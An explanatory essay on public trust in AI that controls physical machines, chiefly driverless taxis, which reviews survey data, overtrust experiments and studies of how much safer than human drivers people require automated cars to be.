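# Public trust in AI that controls dangerous machines, and how its errors compare with human errors

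## What it means to trust an AI that controls a physical machine

Artificial intelligence (AI) now controls some machines that can injure or kill people. It drives taxis in American cities and helps run aircraft, medical devices and industrial plants. Psychologists can study whether people trust these machines, and accident statistics can help us judge whether that trust is justified. Driverless taxis are a good first example because passengers can sometimes choose between AI and a human driver for the same trip.

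Someone who requests an ordinary Uber in Austin or Atlanta may be offered a car from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. According to Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026), the rider has to accept the match, and a rider who declines it or does nothing gets a human driver at the same price. Las Vegas has had a similar arrangement with Motional, a Hyundai-backed company, since 2 December 2026, according to CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas*. Since the fare is the same, the rider weighs other things, such as the wait, whether they want conversation, and which driver is less likely to crash. The rider knows very little about either driver, and the human could be drowsy or the software could meet a situation its developers never anticipated.

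### The control loop

A human driver and an AI driver do the same job in four steps. When a cyclist ahead approaches a parked van, the human driver sees the cyclist (sensing), expects her to swing out around the van (predicting), chooses to slow down instead of overtaking (deciding) and presses the brake (acting). The car slows, the scene changes, and the driver looks again. The steps form a loop because each action changes what the driver senses next, and the person or AI that turns sensing into action closes that loop.

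In a driverless car, software turns sensor data into driving decisions. Waymo describes its own system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Cameras pick up street signs and the colour of traffic lights. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, maps the surroundings in three dimensions, while radar tracks speed and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust. One part of the model combines these signals fast enough for split-second driving. A slower part, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, handles scenes that need interpretation. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for example, this part can prompt the car to turn around or take another route, even if the lanes beside the fire are physically clear. Another component combines the outputs of both parts, predicts what other road users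 will do and generates a path. Separate software then checks the path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.

Not every developer divides the work like this. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design. In a pure version of that design, one model turns camera images directly into steering commands, so the four steps are not separate parts that an engineer could inspect. Waymo, a competitor, argues that this makes it hard to understand how the model reaches its decisions.

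The general name for such a machine is a cyber-physical system, one in which software senses and acts on physical equipment. Greer, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-Physical Systems and Internet of Things*, trace the phrase to Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation in 2006. They reviewed 31 definitions and found the same recurring elements, which were physical equipment, computers, and the sensors and actuators that connect the two. (An actuator is the part that moves, such as a brake, a valve or a pump.) An insulin pump that measures blood sugar and adjusts the dose runs the same kind of loop as the car. Some definitions also count people as components, which is sensible because a human often performs one or more of the steps. An AI controller is the software that chooses the system's physical actions, at least partly by using models that learned from data instead of following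 hand-written rules.

### Partial automation and driverless operation

Cars vary in how much of the driving their software does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The difference between Level 2 and Level 4 matters most for questions of trust.

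In Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and brakes, but a human must watch and be ready to take over. According to SAE's chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the human is driving whenever these features are on, even with feet off the pedals. Ford's BlueCruise, which ordinary buyers can get, is a Level 2 system. In driverless operation, no human in the vehicle has a duty to supervise. Waymo's cars are Level 4, so they do all the driving, but only under certain conditions. Motional's driverless service on Uber, for example, covers the Las Vegas Strip, downtown and shopping districts, but not the airport or highways.

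The same model of car on the same street can run with or without a human supervisor inside. Motional's cars began carrying Uber passengers around Las Vegas in March 2026 with a human behind the wheel, and in December the companies took the humans out, as The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* reports. Before the change, a passenger depended on both the software and a person who could correct it. Now the people who can help are remote staff, who never drive the car but can, for instance, tell it to avoid a road. Evidence about one arrangement therefore doesn't carry over to the other without further argument. A crash under partial automation may come from the software, an inattentive supervisor, or both.

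### Trust and its neighbours

A widely used definition of trust comes from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. The definition fits a taxi passenger well, who has something to lose, expects to arrive safely and can't take the wheel. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) applies it to driverless cars.

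However, Mayer and colleagues were describing trust in someone who appears to act with volition. They point out that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. Whether their account applies to a driverless car depends on whether the car appears to act with volition, as a colleague does, or is more like the weather.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automatic systems, Lee and See argue that people respond to technology socially, so trust affects how they use machines much as it affects how they work with colleagues. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This seems right as psychology, and it doesn't require a self-driving car to have a will of its own. It also helps that the people who run the company behind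 the car do have wills of their own, though a passenger might trust the software and not the company, or the reverse.

The two definitions differ on whether trust is an attitude or a willingness. This matters little for the passenger, because in both, trust comes before the act. In plain terms, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because one expects them to go well.

The grounds for that expectation matter more. Mayer and colleagues name ability, benevolence and integrity. For machines, Lee and See name performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A crash rate is evidence about performance. Someone who understands the crash rate may still hesitate because they doubt the process or suspect that the company cares more about growth than about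 caution.

Several other ideas get mixed up with trust, and the Uber rider can show where they part from it.

Reliance means letting the machine act. A rider who expects the worst may still get into a driverless car because no human driver is free, which is reliance without trust. Trust can also exist without reliance. InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* explains that a rider can set the app to prefer driverless cars and still get a human driver because no Waymo is nearby. Lee and See describe a control-room operator who trusts the automation but has no time to engage it.

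People accept a machine when they are content to use it themselves or to have others use it. Zhang and colleagues treat trust as a strong predictor of acceptance, which makes sense only if the two are separate. A woman who would never ride in a driverless car may still accept such cars on her street because they let her blind neighbour get to work alone.

Confidence is close to trust, but Mayer and colleagues separate the two using a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. A person has confidence if they never consider the alternatives, and trusts if they recognise that things could go wrong and choose to go ahead anyway. On this account, a regular customer who gets into every Waymo as unthinkingly as she steps into a lift has confidence in the car but doesn't trust it.

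In the same model, perceived risk is a person's sense of what she could gain or lose in the situation, apart from her view of the particular driver. She goes ahead if her trust is greater than the perceived risk. A father may trust the software as much on Tuesday as he did on Monday, yet refuse the car on Tuesday because this time his baby is coming along. A count of refusals is therefore a poor measure of distrust, since people may refuse because the stakes are higher.

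### When trust fits the machine

How much people should trust a machine depends on what it can do. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities and leads people to use the machine where they shouldn't, while distrust falls short of them and leads people to reject help the machine could have given.

One of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automatic navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another example, operators at some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so undermined the benefits. On the road, overtrust is mainly a worry with partial automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than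 people* (2026) that many drivers trust Level 2 systems too much, and that the monotony of supervising them wears down drivers' attention.

In ordinary speech, "distrust" means low trust, but Lee and See use it to mean less trust than the machine deserves. Identifying it therefore requires knowing how well the machine performs. A passenger who refuses to ride in an unreliable self-driving car doesn't distrust it in this sense, because their low trust matches the car's reliability.

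How well the machine performs also depends on where it is and what it is doing, and Lee and See argue that trust should vary accordingly. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, but not from city streets. Three of the cars had driven into a construction zone, and the next day another had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, as the Bulgarian newspaper Сега reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). It was consistent for a rider to trust the cars downtown but not on the freeway.

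### Error, failure, crash and harm

Judging how good a machine is requires counting what goes wrong, which can mean counting errors, failures, crashes or harm. An error is a wrong decision by the person or AI controlling the machine. A failure occurs when part or all of the system stops working. A crash is an unintended impact. Harm is injury to people, or damage that someone has to pay for or live with.

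A self-driving car can make an error even when all its sensors and brakes are working. Uber has brought up Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses in Austin, according to Infobae's *Waymo explica por qué dejará de usar autos de Uber en 2028* (2026). Zhang and colleagues describe how, in Phoenix in 2023, a Waymo did not follow a police officer's instruction to divert around an approaching parade, possibly because the software could not recognise the hand signals. This stopped traffic and frustrated the officer and the passengers.

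A machine can fail without crashing. If a lidar unit dies and the car pulls over, the car has lost a function but hit nothing. Engineers plan for such failures. Green's *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?* describes dependability as a system's ability to remain trustworthy through failure, with the help of fail-safes and recovery layers. Real cases can be harder to label. In May 2026, dozens of empty Waymos blocked a dead-end street in Atlanta. They were no use as taxis while they sat there, but Waymo attributed the incident to Uber's routing technology, so whether the cars failed depends on whether that technology counts as part of the system.

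A crash can also cause little or no harm. IIHS notes that until a change to the US federal reporting rules took effect in 2025, a driverless car that scraped its undercarriage while turning into a car park counted as a crash.

The sequence can also occur in a different order or with steps missing. Green imagines a speck of dust on a camera lens that causes the software to read a 30 mph sign as 70, so the car accelerates. In that case, a small loss of sensing comes before the wrong decision. A car that is rear-ended while waiting at a red light has been in a crash without any error by its driver. Zhang and colleagues describe an ambulance stuck in heavy traffic behind a driverless car that is programmed never to mount the kerb. The patient could be harmed without the car crashing or breaking a traffic rule.

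### Two questions

IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four American cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which about 70% of more than 2,000 British adults said they would not feel comfortable at 70 mph in a car with no human control. Together, these findings don't show that the public is wrong. The crash figure comes from one company's cars over about 50 million miles, and the researchers had to judge which incidents a human driver would have reported. The British respondents were considering a different kind of road and may have imagined a much worse car.

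One question is why people distrust the machine when humans err too. Another is how to compare the machine's errors with human errors fairly. The questions are connected, because low trust is a mistake only if the machine is better than people believe.

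## How far the public trusts AI control, in surveys and in behaviour

Most Americans would feel uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026, and 71% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable in one, including 43% who said not at all. A further 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and 7% extremely or very comfortable. Few people in any age, income or regional group were at ease with the idea.

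YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* reports a November 2026 poll in which Britons were the most reluctant, with 73% uneasy. Only 20% of Britons would feel very or fairly comfortable riding in a self-driving car, compared with 26% in France and Germany, 28% in Italy, 30% in Spain, 31% in the United States, 39% in Poland and 43% in Singapore, according to Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. Even in Singapore, slightly more people were uncomfortable than comfortable. In a larger Ipsos survey of 23,722 adults in 31 countries, 36% said they would feel safe in a self-driving car, according to Down To Earth's *Around 47% globally find EVs appealing*.

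### Why surveys disagree

Other American surveys from 2026 asked different questions. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* asked 8,567 adults in February and March how comfortable they would feel in several situations, including riding alone. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) surveyed 1,112 adult citizens between 1 and 5 May. Scripps News reports that Cox Automotive, a car-trade services company, asked whether people were open to using robotaxis.

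| Survey | What Americans were asked | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 23% at least somewhat comfortable |
| Batur and Pendyala | Comfort riding alone in one | 25% somewhat or very comfortable |
| YouGov, May | How safe they would feel as a passenger | 29% very or somewhat safe |
| YouGov's eight countries | Comfort riding in a self-driving car | 31% very or fairly comfortable |
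| YouGov, May | Whether they would want to ride, given the opportunity | 36% would, or already had |
| Cox Automotive | Whether they are open to using robotaxis | 55% open |

Some of the spread probably comes from the answer options. A mildly uneasy person can tell Pew that she is "not too comfortable", but in YouGov's study she has to choose the stronger "fairly uncomfortable". The samples also differ, since YouGov drew its May respondents from people who had signed up to take surveys online, and they may be more relaxed about technology than the people Pew recruits.

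The Cox figure needs more caution, because people can say they are open to something without committing to it. The 55% is also likely to be too high for the country as a whole. Of Cox's respondents, 18% said they had already used a robotaxi, compared with 5% of Americans who had ridden in a driverless car in Pew's survey, 7% in Batur and Pendyala's and 4% in YouGov's. Either Cox reached an unusually adventurous group or many of its respondents understood the question differently.

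Survey results also depend on whether people may decline to choose. When YouGov asked 1,002 US adults to pick between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver, at the same price and convenience, 78% picked the human. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a March 2026 poll of 2,081 Americans in which 56% preferred the human and 12% the robotaxi, leaving about a third who gave neither answer. Many of YouGov's 78% may have had only a slight preference.

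Trends in trust are harder to reconcile than levels of trust. The American Automobile Association (AAA) has asked drivers for years whether they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 13% said they would in January 2025, up from 9% a year earlier, and about six in ten were afraid to. But Kelley Blue Book notes that the figure was 15% in 2022 and that AAA surveyed only 888 people. In a sample of that size, a four-point rise is close to what chance alone could produce.

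The market-research firm JD Power's index of confidence in self-driving vehicles stood at 39 out of 100 in both 2024 and April 2026, when the firm surveyed 2,898 vehicle owners for *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026). Confidence did not rise even though the share of people who could correctly identify full automation grew from 43% to 58% over the same two years.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has the most consistent survey series, because it kept its questions and definitions fixed from 2019 to 2025. Each year it showed about 2,000 people a video explaining the levels of automation and asked how much they would trust a vehicle at each level to avoid a crash. It analysed the answers of licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of the video. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) shows that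 trust in Level 2 (partial automation) rose, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell.

The foundation also surveyed 316 drivers twice, near the beginning and near the end of the period. More than half of those who first preferred a Level 4 or Level 5 car later chose a lower level, while about half of those who first wanted little or no automation chose a higher one. Some movement toward the middle would happen anyway, since a person who starts at the top of a scale can only move down. But the share of the group preferring Level 2 also grew, from 24% to about 32%.

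Depending on the survey, Americans' views of automation are improving, worsening or not changing. I find the foundation's finding the most believable, but its weakness is that it concerns a Level 5 car, which can drive itself anywhere at any time, and no such car exists. Drivers who have lost faith in that idea may still think well of the self-driving taxis in Phoenix.

Comfort is a feeling, but YouGov's May survey also contained a factual question: "Which do you think is currently safer to ride in?" A car with an average person at the wheel was the answer of 65%, and a driverless car the answer of 7%. The insurers' finding that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers has evidently not reached most people, or has not persuaded them. They aren't hostile to the idea of progress, since 38% thought driverless cars had become safer over five years and 22% thought the opposite. Londoners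 combine the two attitudes as well. Most feel uncomfortable with self-driving cars yet tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*

Survey answers also change with the stakes. JD Power found that 54% of vehicle owners had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% had high trust in one to transport children. JD Power describes this as a difference in trust, but it could equally be a difference in perceived risk.

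### Riders and non-riders

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one than people who haven't. In Pew's survey, 40% of riders would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of non-riders. Pew surveyed perhaps 250 riders, so their figure could be off by several points, but chance can't explain a 35-point gap. Batur and Pendyala used a looser threshold and found a similar gap, with 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders at least somewhat comfortable riding alone.

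One explanation is that experience builds trust. A nervous passenger may relax after seeing the car stop for pedestrians and keep to its lane. In the Cox survey, 83% of riders said that riding had improved their view of autonomous vehicles, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds*.

Riders could also be more comfortable than non-riders because people who already trust the technology choose to ride. Batur and Pendyala found that 18% of people with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3% of those with some college education or an associate degree, and that people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65. Younger and more educated people also reported more comfort in general. If they were comfortable before their first ride, the gap would exist even if riding changed nobody's mind.

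In a 2023 survey of robotaxi riders carried by Business Wire, 47% said they had gained trust during a ride, 51% had kept an already high level of trust, and 2% had lost some. This supports both explanations, since the 51% seem to have chosen to ride because they already trusted the cars, while the 47% seem to have learned to trust them by riding. However, the 47% were reporting their earlier attitudes from memory, which is unreliable. The survey also couldn't include people who were too frightened to ride, whose reactions matter most if companies hope to win over the rest of the public.

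An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would recruit people who had never ridden, measure their comfort, and give a random half of them vouchers for free rides. Six months later they would measure everyone's comfort again and compare the voucher group, including people who never used their vouchers, with the comparison group. Comparing only those who rode would bring back the original problem, since the most reluctant people would leave their vouchers unused.

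Suppose that 50% of the voucher group and 10% of the comparison group had taken a ride by then, and average comfort was 4 points higher in the voucher group on a 100-point scale. The vouchers led an extra 40% of the group to ride in driverless cars, so the effect of riding on those people would be 4 ÷ 0.40, or 10 points. The calculation assumes that a voucher affects comfort only by getting people to ride, and it doesn't measure the effect on people who would refuse even a free trip.

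InsideEVs reports on a poll of more than 3,000 US consumers in which people in cities with Waymo service were more accepting of autonomous vehicles. This is weak evidence that the service changed their attitudes, because Waymo chooses its cities and may choose ones where people already like new technology. A better study would measure attitudes before and after Waymo's arrival, and compare the change with that in similar cities still waiting for the service over the same months.

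Both explanations fit the flat national figures, because so few people have ridden. Even if riding caused the entire 35-point gap in Pew's survey, rides by 5% of the population would have raised the national share of people who feel very comfortable by less than two points.

Three-quarters of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and the same proportion thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. Riders and non-riders were about equally likely to hold these views. A pleasant trip may convince someone that the car drives well without making them any less keen on manual control or a community say.

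### Jobs and inequality

Many people object to driverless cars for reasons other than crashes. When YouGov asked Americans in May about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59% selected job losses for human drivers, the same share as selected technical malfunctions. More people expected driverless cars to harm the job market (43%) than to harm road safety (32%). More than 60% of British respondents in YouGov's eight-country study expected a negative effect on jobs, according to Auto Express. A spokesman for the GMB trade union has called for a transition plan for taxi drivers, possibly with a fund to pay for it.

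Behram Wali, who studies urban planning at the University of California San Diego, examined these worries in more detail by analysing the answers of 4,631 US adults on Pew's panel. According to the university's *Americans Don’t Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*, about 85% thought ride-hailing and delivery drivers would lose their jobs if driverless cars became widespread. Over 46% thought the cars would widen the gap between rich and poor, while about 6% thought they would narrow it. The university announced the study in 2026, but Pew had collected the data in November 2021, when far fewer people had seen a driverless taxi.

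Wali found that better-educated and higher-income people were more willing to ride in self-driving cars, but also more likely to believe that the technology would worsen inequality. A software engineer, for example, can enjoy her ride home and still think the cars are bad for the city's taxi drivers. Survey questions about comfort don't measure this objection because they ask only about her own rides.

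A lower crash rate won't reassure a taxi driver who expects to lose his income, and it may not satisfy some passengers either. In the March poll that hi-tech.ua describes, 32% would still choose a human driver even if robotaxis were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe. Some of them may not have believed the guarantee, but others may want to keep drivers in work or like having somebody to help with the luggage. In YouGov's May survey, 49% considered the lack of human assistance a disadvantage.

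Rules might reassure some people who aren't reassured by statistics. In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The group campaigns for such requirements, so its choice of questions may be biased. But YouGov, which doesn't campaign for them, also found that 71% of Americans wanted more regulation of driverless cars.

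### What people do in danger

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether such distrust would lead people to ignore a robot in an emergency, especially one that had just made a mistake. A robot led each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it went into the wrong room on the way and turned in circles. While the participant was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. The same robot now stood outside, pointing towards an exit the participant had never used. The way they had come in was also available and had an exit sign.

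All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it make a mistake a few minutes earlier. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found similar deference in two simulations. Participants saw a rapid series of images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then decided whether to fire a missile. A robot gave its opinion after their first judgement. Its disagreements were random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. Participants still reversed their judgements in most of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially.

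Neither experiment involved real danger. The volunteers in the university building may have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe, and so may have been trusting the researchers more than the robot. In the missile simulation, the researchers tried to make participants take the decisions seriously, but participants knew that no lives were at stake. The results are good evidence that people defer to machines under pressure, but weaker evidence of how often they would do so in a real fire or war.

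These findings are compatible with the surveys because the situations were so different. Pew's respondents had time to compare a driverless car with something familiar, and saying no had no consequences for them. The people in the smoke had little time and no plan, and the robot offered a definite suggestion. Its sign also identified it as an emergency guide, so they could reasonably have assumed that someone had tested it for that purpose. In the missile simulation, people had only glimpsed the images and were unsure of their own judgement, so a confident second opinion was tempting.

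General distrust of AI control therefore does little to stop people from overtrusting a system they are using. A woman who tells a pollster that she would never trust a self-driving car may still look down at her phone after twenty uneventful minutes with partial automation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cites research in which drivers frequently switched off their Level 2 systems or stopped using them, but also other research in which drivers turned to other tasks while such systems were on.

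### The case of driverless trains

Public attitudes to automation can change in opposite directions for different machines. In 2018, 73% of American drivers told AAA that they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63% in its previous survey, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). The survey appeared two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. By 2025, after seven more years of development, the proportion was back to about six in ten.

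From 2019 to 2025, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety asked American drivers how comfortable they would be with full automation in different kinds of transport. They were most comfortable with driverless subways and trains, and that comfort rose over the period. Comfort with robotaxis and buses fell, as did comfort with privately owned and rental cars, which the foundation asked about for a slightly shorter period.

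Familiarity may partly explain how comfortable people are with driverless vehicles. An older survey in six places, reported by London Loves Business, found that 58% of Singaporeans were comfortable with driverless trains but only 29% with driverless taxis. Singapore has run driverless metro trains since 2003. In the United States, where few cities have them, the figures were 28% for trains and 25% for taxis.

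However, trains are an easier case than cars. They run on tracks, usually away from pedestrians and cyclists, and can often stop when they detect a fault. Passengers are used to having no control over them and seldom see the driver. Driverless cars could become as familiar as Singapore's metro and still make people more nervous, because a car has to deal with everyone else on the road.

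## How much safer than a human people require the machine to be

Many Americans would not be satisfied with a driverless car that crashed as often as human drivers do. In a Cox Automotive survey reported by Marketplace, 64% said they would want an autonomous vehicle to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Psychologists have tried to quantify how much safer by measuring the required safety level. This is the lowest level of safety, compared with human drivers, at which a person says they would accept the machine.

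### Two meanings of "10% safer"

Researchers can compare a self-driving car's safety with that of human drivers by crash rate or by rank. A car that is 10% safer by crash rate has 10% fewer crashes than the average driver over the same distance. A car that scores 10% by rank is safer than one driver in ten.

Suppose ten people drive the same long distance and have 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 20 crashes. They have 50 crashes in total, or 5 each on average. A car with 10% fewer crashes than average would have 4.5, but it would be safer than only three of the ten people, because the driver with 20 crashes raises the average. A car that is safer than 10% of these drivers only has to be safer than the worst one, so it could have 10 crashes, twice the average.

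High scores also differ between the measures. In this group, a car safer than 80% of the drivers would have between 1 and 2 crashes, which is 60% to 80% fewer than average. The conversion would be different in a population with fewer terrible drivers. A survey result of "80" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure the respondents used.

### Three American studies

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reported three studies with 4,566 participants in total. In each study, about half the participants stated the safety level they would require of a self-driving car, and the rest stated the level they would require of a human driver. All participants also rated their own driving.

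Study 1 used the crash measure and a YouGov sample of 1,745 Americans. One group imagined that Uber and Lyft offered self-driving cars, and the other imagined that the companies published safety data on each human driver. Participants used a slider to set the minimum safety level they would accept, from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. At 75% and 90% safer, clearly more people would accept a human driver than a machine.

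The same people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. Most people can be safer than average by this measure, so the high answer isn't necessarily overconfidence. In the group of ten above, seven drivers have fewer crashes than average, and if everyone drove like the people in the middle, who have 3 crashes each, 40% of the crashes would disappear. The slider also went no lower than zero, so nobody could say that they drove worse than average.

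Study 2 fixed both problems by asking 896 people about safety rank, since only half of all drivers can be in the safer half. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of US drivers. People again required more safety from the machine than from a human driver, except at the lowest safety levels, where more people accepted the machine. Nineteen people would ride in a self-driving car ranked at the bottom, while one person would ride with a human driver ranked there. Shariff and colleagues suggest that the nineteen were enthusiasts who would enjoy the ride whatever the car's safety record.

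The question in Study 2 was also flawed, because it mixed two measures of safety. Participants read an explanation based on a person's lifetime chance of dying in a crash, which would fall from 1 in 600 to 1 in 1,200 in a car that was 50% safer, but they then used a slider to choose what percentage of drivers the car should outdo. Someone who chose 50 may have meant that the car should halve the number of deaths.

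Study 3 tested whether making people more modest about their own driving would lower the level of safety they require of the machine. In May 2018 the researchers recruited 1,925 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. They told a random half that most people overrate themselves, with looks, teaching and driving as examples. People who read this placed themselves at the 61st percentile of drivers on average, compared with the 73rd among those who didn't.

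Across the whole study, people required a self-driving car to reach the 79th percentile and a human driver to reach the 68th. The lesson in modesty lowered the level they required of human drivers but had no detectable effect on the level for self-driving cars.

All of these choices were hypothetical, and the third study ran about two months after the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, so the 79th percentile may be a poor guide to what people would require today. The gap between the standards for humans and machines is more reliable, because both groups answered at the same time and on the same scale.

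Some newer polls don't measure how much safer than human drivers self-driving cars must be, but they suggest that resistance remains strong. In a survey by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, described in CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem*, 42% of Americans said they would remain opposed even if assured that the cars were 100% safe.

### Tolerable risk in China and South Korea

Asking people to name a percentage encourages them to pick a round number. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) avoided this by asking 499 people in China to judge a series of specific risks. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and analysed both sets of answers.

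Each participant read statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes" and said how acceptable that risk was. The risks of death ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. One group judged them only for ordinary cars and the other only for self-driving cars. The researchers fitted a curve linking each risk to the share of people who accepted it, and used the curve to estimate the risk that a given share would accept. The table shows the risk that half of the participants would accept, in deaths per 10 million people per year.

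| Country | Accepted from human-driven cars | Accepted from self-driving cars | Actual road deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 100 | 22 | 850 |
| China | 21 | 5 | 1,880 |

In both countries, people accepted the risk from a self-driving car as readily as the risk from a human driver only if the self-driving car was four to five times as safe. When the researchers averaged over levels of acceptance from 30% to 80% of participants, the ratio was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. It was lower for crashes that caused only injury (4.0 and 2.4) or property damage (3.5 in both). A car that is five times as safe has 80% fewer deaths. The similarity to the 79 in the American study may be a coincidence, because the American figure is a rank.

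Liu and colleagues tested the ratio by telling 120 young South Koreans about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as the average driver. They compared the answers with those of students in an earlier study who had judged an average human taxi driver. The two groups found the risk equally acceptable and were about equally willing to ride. With so few participants, the test could have missed a modest difference, but it supports the survey's result.

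The researchers call a car "tolerable" if it is four to five times as safe as current traffic, and "broadly acceptable" if half of the participants would accept its risk outright. To be broadly acceptable in South Korea, a car would have to be nearly 40 times as safe as current traffic, and in China several hundred times as safe.

The last column of the table is a reason to doubt the higher standard. In South Korea, actual road deaths were more than eight times the level that half of the participants would accept from human drivers, and in China they were about 90 times that level. People in both countries use the roads anyway because they need to get around. The researchers also acknowledge that many people find it hard to judge the difference between one in a million and one in ten million. The ratio between the levels accepted for the two kinds of car is less affected by these problems,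 since they apply to both groups.

### Overrating one's own driving

Shariff and colleagues attribute part of the gap to algorithm aversion, a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better. This term mostly describes the gap rather than explaining what causes it.

One possible explanation is the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to think they are better than most others. A woman who believes she is safer than three-quarters of drivers has good reason to refuse a car that is only slightly safer than average, because by her own estimate it would crash more often than she does.

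In the first two American studies, people who rated their own driving more highly required the machine to be safer, and in Study 1 this self-rating predicted the level of safety they required better than age or gender did. But participants gave both answers on sliders, so the correlation could instead come from some people's tendency to drag every slider to the right.

The experiment in Study 3 is better evidence, and it counts against overconfidence as an explanation of the gap. Participants became more modest and lowered their requirement for human drivers, but their requirement for machines hardly changed. Overconfidence may explain why people set a high standard for any driver, but not why they set a higher one for machines.

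The effect could matter more when the machine replaces a person's own driving than when it replaces a taxi driver's. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites research by Agarwal and De Freitas in which American consumers preferred less automation for themselves than for other people. They did so because they had a flattering view of their own driving, not because they thought the cars would perform differently for others.

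A low opinion of human drivers seems to do little to raise people's opinion of AI driving. Rafe and Das tested whether people who think their neighbours drive badly are keener on AI, as they should be if people resist automation because they think human driving is good. They used a 2024 Pew survey in which 49% of Americans said that people in their area were driving less safely than five years earlier. People who worried more about speeding, drink-driving and phone use rated AI driving slightly higher compared with human driving. However, they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which lowered their rating of AI driving and almost cancelled out the first effect.

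### Loss of control

The engineer Chauncey Starr argued in 1969 that society tolerates far greater risks from activities people choose than from those imposed on them. According to Liu and colleagues, he inferred acceptable risk from the risks people already ran, assuming that society had found a good balance between the dangers and benefits of existing technologies. Later psychologists, including Paul Slovic, asked people directly and found that a technology seems riskier and less acceptable when people see it as uncontrollable, new or potentially catastrophic.

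Loss of control is an obvious worry for someone who gives up the steering wheel. Cox found that most Americans still want to be able to take over. Rafe and Das also cite a study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. This is consistent with a worry about control, because a cyclist never controls the car behind her and so loses no control when software replaces its driver.

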